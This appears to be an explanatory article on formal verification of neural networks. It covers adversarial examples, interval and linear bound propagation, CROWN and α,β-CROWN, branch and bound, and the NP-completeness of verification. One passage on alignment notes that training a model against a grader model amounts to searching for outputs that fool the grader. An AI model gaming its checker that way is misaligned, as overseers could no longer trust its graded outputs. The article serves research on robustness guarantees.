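# Worst-case guarantees on the outputs of learned policies under adversarial inputs

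## What does it mean to bound a policy's outputs in the worst case?

A learned policy is a computer program built from a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs score well. It takes an input (a photograph, a set of sensor readings, a passage of text) and returns an output, such as a label, a steering command or more text. Builders usually judge a policy by its average score on examples held back from training. A worst-case guarantee is stronger than a good average score because it is a proof that no input from a stated set, even one chosen by an adversary, can push the output past a stated limit. Programs that search for such proofs have competed every year since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the problem as open.

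### Networks and adversarial examples

These policies are nearly always neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a grid of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without these nonlinear functions, the whole stack would reduce to a single linear formula. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that they allow a network to approximate any continuous function.

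Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The input (0.5, 0.5) gives 1 + 0 = 1. A classifier is a larger network of the same kind that outputs one score for each possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score.

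Language models use a design called the transformer. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network's layers then repeatedly revise each token's list using the others, giving more weight to some tokens than to others. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model is still a function from inputs to outputs, but its inputs are strings of symbols, and there is no obvious way to measure a small difference between two sentences as there is between two photographs.

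An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly altered on purpose so that a network gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the first account of them. In one experiment, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the digits, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Calculated changes of only about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, because an optimisation procedure had chosen their direction. Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will almost never hit. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) presents a classifier that correctly labels a picture of a sloth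 with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, roughly two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, the classifier labels the picture "race car" with the same confidence.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed networks' vulnerability to small perturbations to their largely linear behaviour, which lets many tiny changes, each in the right direction, add up. Untrained networks can be vulnerable too, so bad training is not the only cause. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with random weights. They proved that, with probability at least 0.95, a single step along the network's gradient flips the answer. For typical inputs, the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√d,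 where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of values in it. For an image of 150,000 values, that is about a quarter of one percent of the input's length, up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it does not strictly cover ReLU, though they conjecture that it extends to ReLU.

### Average case and worst case

Suppose a policy fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests will all pass with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, which is about 0.999, and even a billion tests will miss the fault about 37% of the time. The policy is excellent by the usual standards of testing, but it fails every time against an adversary who can find and submit the bad input. Unlike average performance, worst-case performance doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, only on whether a bad input exists within the adversary's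 reach.

The difference already mattered for one of the first policies anyone tried to verify. *Reluplex* (2017) concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks were to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the networks accept a continuum of distances, angles and speeds, so no finite sample can rule out a wrong advisory on inputs that were not tested. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that navigated mazes as well as people on average but failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. Random sampling almost never produced such a maze, while a directed search did.

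Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make capable AI systems do what their makers intend, care about the worst case because a single failure of a powerful enough system might do irreversible damage, so a low failure rate offers little reassurance. The adversary can also be a training process rather than a person. The safety research nonprofit FAR.AI points out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that many alignment proposals rely on a second model to grade or check the main one. Training the main model for high grades then amounts to a search for outputs that fool the grader. Even highly skilled policies can be vulnerable. The same essay describes an adversary that beat the superhuman Go program KataGo in 97% of games after training with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The guarantee alignment researchers want is modest in one way,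 since it allows a policy to make many ordinary mistakes as long as it never does anything catastrophic, but it is hard to define "catastrophic" as a formula over text.

### The problem as a formula

A guarantee needs an input set, a specification and a proof. The input set S contains everything the adversary may choose. The specification states which outputs are acceptable for those inputs. To turn it into arithmetic, verification researchers use a margin m(x), a number computed from the output that is positive exactly when the specification holds. The task is to prove that

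min { m(x) : x ∈ S } > 0

For a classifier, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the wrong ones. If the margin stays above zero throughout S, no choice in S changes the predicted label.

The two-input network above has a worst-case bound that is short to prove. Let S be the square where both inputs range from 0 to 1, and let the specification require an output below 2.5, so that m = 2.5 − f. If x₁ is at least x₂, both ReLUs pass their inputs through and f = 2x₁, which is at most 2. Otherwise the second ReLU gives zero and f = x₁ + x₂, which is below 2. The worst-case bound on the output is therefore 2, and the margin never drops below 0.5. This proof is a certificate that anyone can check, and it covers all of the infinitely many inputs in S.

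The guarantee covers only inputs in S. A proof about changes in brightness does not cover a rotated picture, and Albarghouthi notes that nobody can list every variation that ought to be harmless. The specification can also be wrong. One property in *Reluplex* requires that when an intruding aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (the system follows the advisory with the lowest score). The program proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. A second property requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions, and the program found violations in 35 networks. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the requirement was too strict. Albarghouthi and others hold that specification is harder than verification.

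### Small changes, local and global

Most published guarantees take S to be all small changes to one known input, which requires a measure of "small". Let δ₁, …, δ_d be the changes to the input's d values. The L-infinity distance is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The L2 distance is the straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). An L-infinity limit, usually written ε, lets the adversary alter every value by up to ε. An L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the adversary may change many values slightly or one value by a larger amount.

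L∞ and L2 distances behave quite differently in high dimensions. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. Shifting every value by 2/255, which nobody would notice, produces an L2 distance of about 0.43. A change of the same L2 size to a single value would move it almost halfway from black to full brightness. A radius in one measure therefore cannot be compared with a radius in the other without conversion. Checking every allowed input is also infeasible, because a single photograph has about 10²¹⁴⁷ variants if each value may move by up to two brightness steps either way.

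A local guarantee covers one input, such as a photograph, and its near neighbours, so a new photograph needs its own proof. A global guarantee covers the whole input space. Taken literally, global robustness would rule out any classifier that gives more than one answer, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Athavale and colleagues therefore require nearby inputs to receive the same label only when the network is confident about both. This condition applies to every pair of inputs, which makes it much harder to verify than a local one. They report that local tools scale to thousands of neurons, the earlier global state of the art to 15 ReLUs, and their own tool to 500. The ACAS Xu properties lie between local and global guarantees, since each covers a broad region of flight conditions that engineers can describe in words.

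### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification or find an input that breaks it. It is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods that are all sound, but many are incomplete because they approximate to save time.

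Athavale and colleagues apply a fast approximate method to the toy network and obtain an output range from 0 to 3. The true range is 0 to 2, so the computed range is safe but loose. It is enough to prove that the output stays below 3.5, but not that it stays below 2.5, which is also true. A verifier with only this range would have to answer "unknown" for the 2.5 bound.

An "unknown" result wastes time and may lead to a usable policy being rejected, but a false "proved" could put a dangerous policy into service. The scoring in the 2026 competition reflects this difference. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit; a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the offending input, which the judges can check by running it through the network. A claim of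 proof is harder to check. *SoundnessBench* (2024) notes that if only one verifier reports success and no other can find a violation, there is no ready way to test whether the proof is valid.

### From proofs to percentages

Researchers summarise the robustness of a classifier by counting test inputs. Ordinary accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly when nobody interferes. True robust accuracy is the share on which it stays correct for every allowed change, and for networks of any size this number is usually out of reach. What researchers can measure lies on either side of it. Certified accuracy counts the inputs for which a verifier has a proof. Empirical robust accuracy counts the inputs that survive the strongest attacks tried, an attack being a search for an allowed change that breaks the specification. For the same network, test inputs and allowed changes, the four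 always stand in this order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ ordinary accuracy

The first step holds because a sound proof implies robustness, but a robust input may lack a proof. The second holds because attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist. Under the definitions in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), surviving an attack means only that nobody has found an adversarial example yet. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) notes that a stronger attack lowers the reported figure and brings it closer to the true value. The last step holds because the allowed changes include leaving the input unchanged. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) also uses the chain to check software, since a successful attack on a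 certified input would mean the certificate was wrong.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report results for two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 2/255 in the L-infinity norm. They trained the first network only to withstand attacks, then used it as a teacher for the second, whose training also rewarded provable bounds.

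| Network | Certified | True robust | Empirical robust | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for provable bounds | 65.20% | 65.20% to 68.38% | 68.38% | 79.21% |
| Trained against attacks only | about 0% | about 0% to 72.41% | 72.41% | 88.67% |

The first network's worst-case accuracy is known to within about three percentage points, the share of images that neither the verifier nor the attacks could settle. The second network is more accurate and withstands the known attacks better, but its worst-case accuracy is uncertain by 72 points. The "about 0%" comes from a small trial in which the verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images robust within a limit of 1,000 seconds. This lack of proofs is not evidence that the network is fragile, and it may well be the more robust of the two, although nobody can show this.

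## How is a bound on a network's output computed?

No computer can run a network on every input in S, but a verifier can push a whole set of inputs through the network at once. At each layer it works out a simple set that is certain to contain every value the layer can produce, and the set at the last layer gives a worst-case bound. Simpler sets are faster to compute with and usually looser. A network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods differ:

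y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

For negative x, both ReLUs return zero, so y = 0. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first is active, and y = x. Above 0.5, both are active, and y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. The output rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to zero, so its true range is [0, 0.5]. Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 0.6. The network satisfies this, but the methods that need less computation cannot prove it.

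### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network. Take the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x in [−1, 1]. The first ReLU returns a value in [0, 1]. Since 2x − 1 lies in [−3, 1], the second ReLU also returns a value in [0, 1]. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 and at most 1 − 0, which gives [−1, 1]. This bound is sound but four times as wide as the true range, [0, 0.5].

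For a full layer the calculation is easiest with midpoints and radii. If the layer's inputs lie between l and u, let μ = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2. An affine layer, which computes Wx + b, turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the grid W with its minus signs removed. The outputs lie between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of the interval. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the cost of the whole procedure at about two ordinary runs of the network. Interval arithmetic was not new. They used it because it is cheap enough to run at every step of training, which lets a network adapt until its interval bounds become tight. For a network trained in the usual way the bounds are often very loose.

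In the example, the upper limit of 1 combines ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x = 1, with ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. No input meets both conditions. The intervals give each unit's range but don't capture that both units depend on the same x.

This error compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate it with a layer that computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ from two inputs between −1 and 1. If the next layer adds the two results, the output is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but the interval bound is [−4, 4]. If a network kept repeating their first layer, every two layers would double the true range and quadruple the interval, so after 20 layers the bound would be about a thousand times too wide, even with no ReLUs. They also measured the effect on real networks by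 using intervals in place of a tighter method for some hidden layers. With four layers of 256 units, the output bounds changed by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792.

Gowal and colleagues avoid some of the looseness that the last layer adds when bounding a classifier's margin, which is the difference between the correct label's score and a wrong label's score. They subtract the two labels' rows of weights first and bound the difference directly. Whatever the two scores have in common then cancels out, which it would not if each score were bounded separately and the bounds subtracted.

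### Linear relaxation

That trick can be extended to the whole network if the verifier keeps formulas in place of ranges. Affine layers cause no difficulty, because a linear formula of a linear formula is linear. The ReLUs do, and how much depends on the range [l, u] of the ReLU's input z. If l is at least 0, the output h equals z. If u is at most 0, h is zero. Units of these two sorts are stable, and a straight line describes them exactly. An unstable unit has l below zero and u above it, so its graph has a bend inside the range. The usual relaxation replaces the bent line with a triangle:

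h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two inequalities set the lower boundary, which is the ReLU's graph itself. The third sets the upper boundary, which is the chord between the graph's endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together they enclose a triangle of area |l|u/2. This is the smallest region that contains the graph and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

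In the example the first unit has l = −1 and u = 1, so its chord is (x + 1)/2. The second has l = −3 and u = 1, and its chord is (z + 3)/4, which is again (x + 1)/2 once 2x − 1 replaces z. The output is therefore at most

(x + 1)/2 − max(0, 2x − 1)

which peaks at 0.75 when x = 0.5. It is at least max(0, x) − (x + 1)/2, which bottoms out at −0.5 when x = 0. The triangle relaxation gives [−0.5, 0.75], a clear improvement on [−1, 1] but still not enough to prove that y stays below 0.6.

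Finding these extremes in a larger network requires solving a linear program, which means maximising a linear expression under linear inequalities. Linear program solvers are reliable, but they are slow on large networks and hard to run on the GPUs that make neural networks fast. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that needs no solver. CROWN keeps the chord as the upper bound but replaces the triangle's two lower edges with a single lower bound, h ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

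CROWN works backwards from the output. For an upper bound:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last ReLU layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is linear in the inputs to those ReLUs.
3. Substitute the affine layer that produced those inputs, and repeat from step 2 until only the network's own input x is left.

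The result is an inequality, y ≤ a·x + c, that holds for every x in S. If S is a box, the right-hand side is largest when each input with a positive coefficient is at the top of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the bottom. Because terms cancel before the ranges are used, the bound is exact for Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example.

The procedure needs l and u for every hidden unit before it can draw the lines. A program computes them one layer at a time by running the same procedure with each hidden unit treated as the output. For m layers of n units, the total work grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. Exact methods at the time could take hours on networks with 300 units.

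### Choosing the slopes

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, but some give much better ones. In the example the upper bound is

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1)

where α is the second unit's lower slope. With α = 0 the right-hand side reaches 1, and with α = 1 it reaches 3. With α = 0.25 the x terms cancel and leave a constant 0.75, which is as good as the full triangle.

The 2018 version of CROWN always set α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Here that rule picks 0 for the second unit, and the resulting bound of 1 is no better than the interval bound. On bigger networks, the rule certified perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did, an earlier method that made the lower line parallel to the chord. In this tiny network, Fast-Lin's choice happens to be the best possible. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) explains that lines that fit individual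 units more tightly can still produce a looser bound on the output. Whether a slope helps tighten that bound depends on the rest of the network.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore choose the slopes by optimisation. Their method, now known as α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by following the gradient of the bound, much as training adjusts weights. Any slope in the permitted range is sound, so the bound is valid whenever the program stops. With the best slopes, it matches the bound from the linear program built with the same l and u. It can also be tighter, because α-CROWN tunes the slopes used to compute the hidden units' ranges too. This can narrow the ranges and so shrink the triangles, whereas l and u are fixed in the linear program.

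No choice of slope brings the example's bound under 0.75 as long as x ranges over all of [−1, 1]. At x = 0.5 the relaxation allows the first unit to return 0.75 and the second to return 0, although the true values are 0.5 and 0. This happens because the relaxation encloses each unit separately and loses part of what their shared input implies about the pair. The smallest convex region around both units together would give exactly 0.5, but such joint regions become very complicated as units are added. Researchers call the limit on unit-by-unit methods the convex relaxation barrier. In a deep network the error also compounds, because a loose range at one layer produces larger triangles at the next.

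### Branch and bound

A verifier can get past this limit by cutting the problem into pieces. Cut the example at x = 0, where the first ReLU bends. On the left half both units are off and y is exactly 0. On the right half the first unit is always on and returns x, while the second unit's input now runs from −1 to 1 and its chord becomes x. The lower bound is then x − x = 0. The upper bound is

y ≤ x − α(2x − 1) = (1 − 2α)x + α

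With α = 0 this reaches 1 at x = 1, and with α = 1 it reaches 1 at x = 0. With α = 0.5 the x terms cancel and it is 0.5 everywhere. The two halves together give [0, 0.5], the true range, which proves the specification. This proof took both the cut and a well-chosen slope. A verifier restricted to slopes of 0 and 1 would have had to cut again.

This strategy is called branch and bound. The program keeps a list of open pieces and computes a bound on the margin for each one. It closes a piece if the bound is positive and otherwise splits it in two. The program stops when every piece is closed, which proves the specification, or when it finds a real input that violates the specification.

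*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small network whose specification is false. The first bound on the margin is −2.1, but the suspected violation is harmless when run through the network, so the bound is a false alarm. Splitting the problem produces two more false alarms. Another round of splitting leaves four pieces, of which two are proved safe, one gives another false alarm and one contains a real violation. The paper's method tries the most suspicious pieces first and was up to 80 times faster than existing approaches on CIFAR-10 problems. The order matters most when a violation exists, because proving a true specification means proving every piece safe anyway.

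One of the two ways to make the cuts is to divide the input range. With enough cuts, even intervals will succeed. Cutting the example at 0.58 and 0.75 gives three pieces with interval upper bounds of 0.58, 0.59 and 0.5. This method suits controllers with a handful of sensor readings. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule for choosing which input to cut, which is to pick the one whose range multiplied by its coefficient in the current linear bound is largest. But a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and cutting each of them in half once would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces, far too many to check.

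For images, verifiers usually split on the sign of a hidden ReLU's input. (In the example, the two kinds of cut coincide because the first ReLU's input is x itself.) Once the verifier has split every unstable unit, the network is linear on each piece and no error remains, so the method is complete. With k unstable units there may be 2ᵏ pieces. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect any method to avoid exponential growth in every case.

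### The exact encoding

The same choice between on and off can be written into the constraints. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable ReLU a switch a that must equal 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Minimizing the margin under them is a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers, and a general-purpose solver can find the true minimum.

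The example has two switches and so four settings. With both off, y = 0. With only the first on, y = x for x up to 0.5. With both on, y = 1 − x for x from 0.5 upwards. Having only the second on is impossible because x would have to be both at most 0 and at least 0.5. The maximum of y over the possible settings is 0.5.

Solvers let a take any value between 0 and 1, solve the resulting linear program, and fix switches one at a time only where they need to, so they do not normally try every setting. Letting a vary this way turns the four inequalities back into the triangle, because the third gives a ≥ h/u, and putting a = h/u into the fourth gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The exact encoding thus leads to the same relaxation and the same kind of search, which an off-the-shelf program carries out.

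Stable units need no switch, so good values of l and u save a lot of computation. Tjeng and colleagues first compute intervals and use slower linear programs only for units that the intervals leave undecided. In one experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed l and u for all possible images instead of the small region around the test image, the average rose to 58 seconds. With these savings, they handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs and were the first to measure the true robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier. An adversarial example existed within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images, and they proved that the others had none. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes the encoding as still popular because it is simple, and also links the computation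 it requires to the quality of l and u.

### How α,β-CROWN puts the parts together

The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition. It combines CROWN's backward pass, adjustable slopes and branch and bound, and runs almost entirely on GPUs. The α refers to the slopes, and the β to a second set of adjustable numbers that solve a problem caused by splitting on ReLUs.

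A split adds a condition on a hidden unit, such as z ≥ 0, which the original CROWN cannot include as a constraint. In the example, no input turns the first unit off and the second on. A program that only fixes the two units this way gets y = −(2x − 1) = 1 − 2x, which reaches 3 over x in [−1, 1], far above 0.6. With no unstable unit left to split, the program could not rule out this piece, even though it contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues handled such cases by calling a linear-programming solver.

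Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to do it within the backward pass. On the piece in question, −x and 2x − 1 are both at least zero, so adding positive multiples of them to an upper bound keeps it valid:

y ≤ 1 − 2x + β₁(−x) + β₂(2x − 1)

Setting β₁ = 2t and β₂ = 1 + t for any positive t cancels the x terms and leaves y ≤ −t. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the bound drops below every number, so the piece must be empty. For pieces that are not empty, the same multipliers tighten the bound by including the split's conditions on the inputs. Wang and colleagues proved that, with the best α and β, the method gives the same answer as a linear program that includes the split conditions, and that branch and bound using this method is complete.

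The gain comes mostly from examining more pieces. On one CIFAR-10 network, an older verifier that solved a linear program for each piece averaged 2,368 seconds per problem and failed to finish 36% of the problems within an hour. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN averaged 226 seconds and left 6% unfinished. In that time it examined about 510,000 pieces on average, compared with 1,000 for the older verifier, because a GPU can bound a large batch of pieces together.

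Li and colleagues describe the usual order of steps. The program first searches for a violation by following the gradient towards a smaller margin from many starting points in S, moving each point back into S whenever it leaves. If this attack finds a violation, the program stops. Otherwise, it tries a single pass of bound propagation, which settles the easy cases. It uses branch and bound on the rest, running further attacks on the pieces, until every piece is verified or time runs out.

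A slower alternative to splitting is a tighter relaxation. A semidefinite relaxation starts from the fact that a ReLU satisfies h(h − z) = 0 and keeps track of products between pairs of values, so it retains relations between units that the triangles lose. PRIMA, another tool, encloses small groups of units jointly. Wang and colleagues compared these approaches on a single MNIST network trained to resist attacks, with 200 test images and changes of up to 0.3 per pixel:

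| Method | Certified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN alone | 1.0% | 0.1 seconds |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 43.4% | more than 20 hours |
| PRIMA | 44.5% | 136 seconds |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | 70.5% | 21 seconds |

Attacks succeeded often enough to show that the true figure is at most 76.5%. Every row uses the same network, so the difference between 1% and 70.5% comes entirely from how well the verifier computes its bounds.

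Different verifiers also succeed on different inputs, and a sound proof from any of them is enough to certify an input. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs a fast verifier first and a slower one only on the inputs left uncertified. On an MNIST network, the combination took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slower, semidefinite verifier alone. It also raised certified accuracy from 22% to 36%, partly because the semidefinite verifier sometimes failed to converge.

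Memory often limits how far these methods can scale. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of nearly 27 gigabytes when they ran CROWN on a network built around such a layer. They halved the peak by dividing the work between two GPUs. However, they found that during branch and bound the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights. Each hidden unit's range can have its own set of slopes for all the earlier layers, so Wang and colleagues make the units in a layer share one set.

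### Cutting planes and other nonlinear functions

Two additions since 2021 have extended this design. One is the cutting plane, an extra linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation do not. In the example, let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs. The inequality

h₁ − h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/3

holds for every x in [−1, 1], as one can check on each of the three stretches where the network is linear. It ties the two units together, which the triangles do not. Added to the triangle relaxation, it lowers the upper bound from 0.75 to 6/11, or about 0.545, and so proves that y stays below 0.6 without any split.

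Cuts can help even with a single unit. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At the corner (1, 0) the true output is 0, but the triangle allows values up to 0.25 because it uses only the range of the sum, not the square the inputs come from. This gap can grow with the unit's number of inputs.

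The main difficulty is finding good cuts. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, a version of the backward pass that accepts any linear cut, and took the cuts from a general mixed-integer solver. A later method, BICCOS, extracts them from the branch-and-bound search. If the search shows that a combination of on and off units is impossible, such as the second unit on and the first off in the example, the program can express this as an inequality between switches and apply it to all the remaining pieces. Ladner and colleagues list both methods among the components of the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN. For small networks, α,β-CROWN still falls back on the exact mixed-integer encoding, with l and u supplied by α-CROWN.

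The other addition concerns functions that are not made of straight pieces. Transformers multiply computed values together when they weigh tokens against each other, and the physics of a robot arm involves sines. CROWN can handle any function that has a line below it and a line above it over a known range. Where a sine curve bulges upwards, Li and colleagues use the chord as the lower line and a tangent as the upper one. For a product xy in which x is at least lₓ and y at least l_y, the fact that (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives

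xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y

and similar inequalities bound the product from above. Branch and bound is less straightforward here. A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one cut at zero, but a sine or a product is still curved on every piece, however small. An extension called GenBaB lets α,β-CROWN split on such functions too. Each cut shrinks the gap between the lines without closing it, so a specification that holds with room to spare needs a finite number of cuts, and one that holds only barely can exhaust any time limit.

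## Why is the exact answer hard to compute?

Branch and bound and the exact encoding both rely on a search that can grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs. *Reluplex* shows that deciding whether some input violates a specification on a ReLU network is NP-complete, which suggests that no cleverer algorithm will avoid this growth in every case. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give such a method for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP, which hardly any computer scientist expects.

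### A logic puzzle written as a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, work with a formula of this shape:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

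The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. An "or" of three terms becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − sum of the three terms)

If all three terms are 0, this gives 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one term is 1, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number, so the result is exactly 1 however many terms are true. In the middle clause the terms are 1 − a, b and 1 − c, and the expression simplifies to

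1 − ReLU(a + c − b − 1)

This clause is false only when a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. That assignment gives ReLU(1) = 1 and a result of 0, while the other seven assignments give 1. The last layer adds the clause results, so the output is 3 exactly when all three clauses are true.

Suppose the specification requires an output below 3. An input that violates it solves the puzzle (here, b and d true and the rest false), and proving the specification proves that the puzzle has no solution. Since the network is about the same size as the formula, a sound and complete verifier that always ran in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

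One gap remains because a network also accepts fractions. If every input is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause counts as true, whatever the formula. The network needs a second part to reject inputs other than 0 and 1. *Reluplex* computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and requires the result to be at most ε. This condition was meant to hold only near 0 and 1, but Sälzer and Lange noticed that it holds everywhere between them. At x = 0.5, for example, both ReLUs return zero. They instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which equals |x − ½| and, within that range, reaches ½ only at 0 and 1.

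Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem belongs to NP, and the theorem still holds after both corrections. The original proof treats a violating input as the solution to check, but it does not show that such an input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead check a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. With that list fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can find a violating input or show that the list allows none in polynomial time.

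An input that violates the specification is itself a short proof of the violation. Because the problem is NP-complete, however, a certificate that the specification holds could be too long to write down, as well as hard to find. Most computer scientists expect that some unsolvable 3-SAT formulas have no short proof of unsolvability in any proof system, and the same would then be true of some specifications that hold.

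### Small networks and approximate answers

Restricting the shape of the network does not remove the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange fit the whole construction into one hidden layer and one output:

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's three terms)

The first sum runs over the n variables and the second over the clauses. Two ReLUs compute each absolute value, so the example needs only 11 ReLUs. With inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts from the output for each false clause. The output can therefore reach n/2, which is 2 in the example, exactly when the formula has a solution. The problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even if all weights and constants come from a set of three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number. If the number of ReLUs stays below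 a fixed limit, so does the number of on-off lists, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

The same network shows that an approximate answer is no easier to guarantee. If the formula has no solution, y never exceeds n/2 − 1, because rounding each input value to the nearer of 0 and 1 always leaves some clause false, with all three of its terms rounded to 0. Let s be the total distance those terms moved, assuming they involve different variables. Before rounding, the first sum was at least s short of n/2 and the clause subtracted at least 1 − s, so y was at least 1 short of n/2. The maximum is therefore n/2 if the formula has a solution and at most n/2 − 1 if it doesn't. A verifier whose upper bound was always less than 1 above the maximum could distinguish these cases and so solve 3-SAT. Multiplying the output by 1,000 widens the gap to 1,000. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time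 method can guarantee any fixed accuracy on all ReLU networks.

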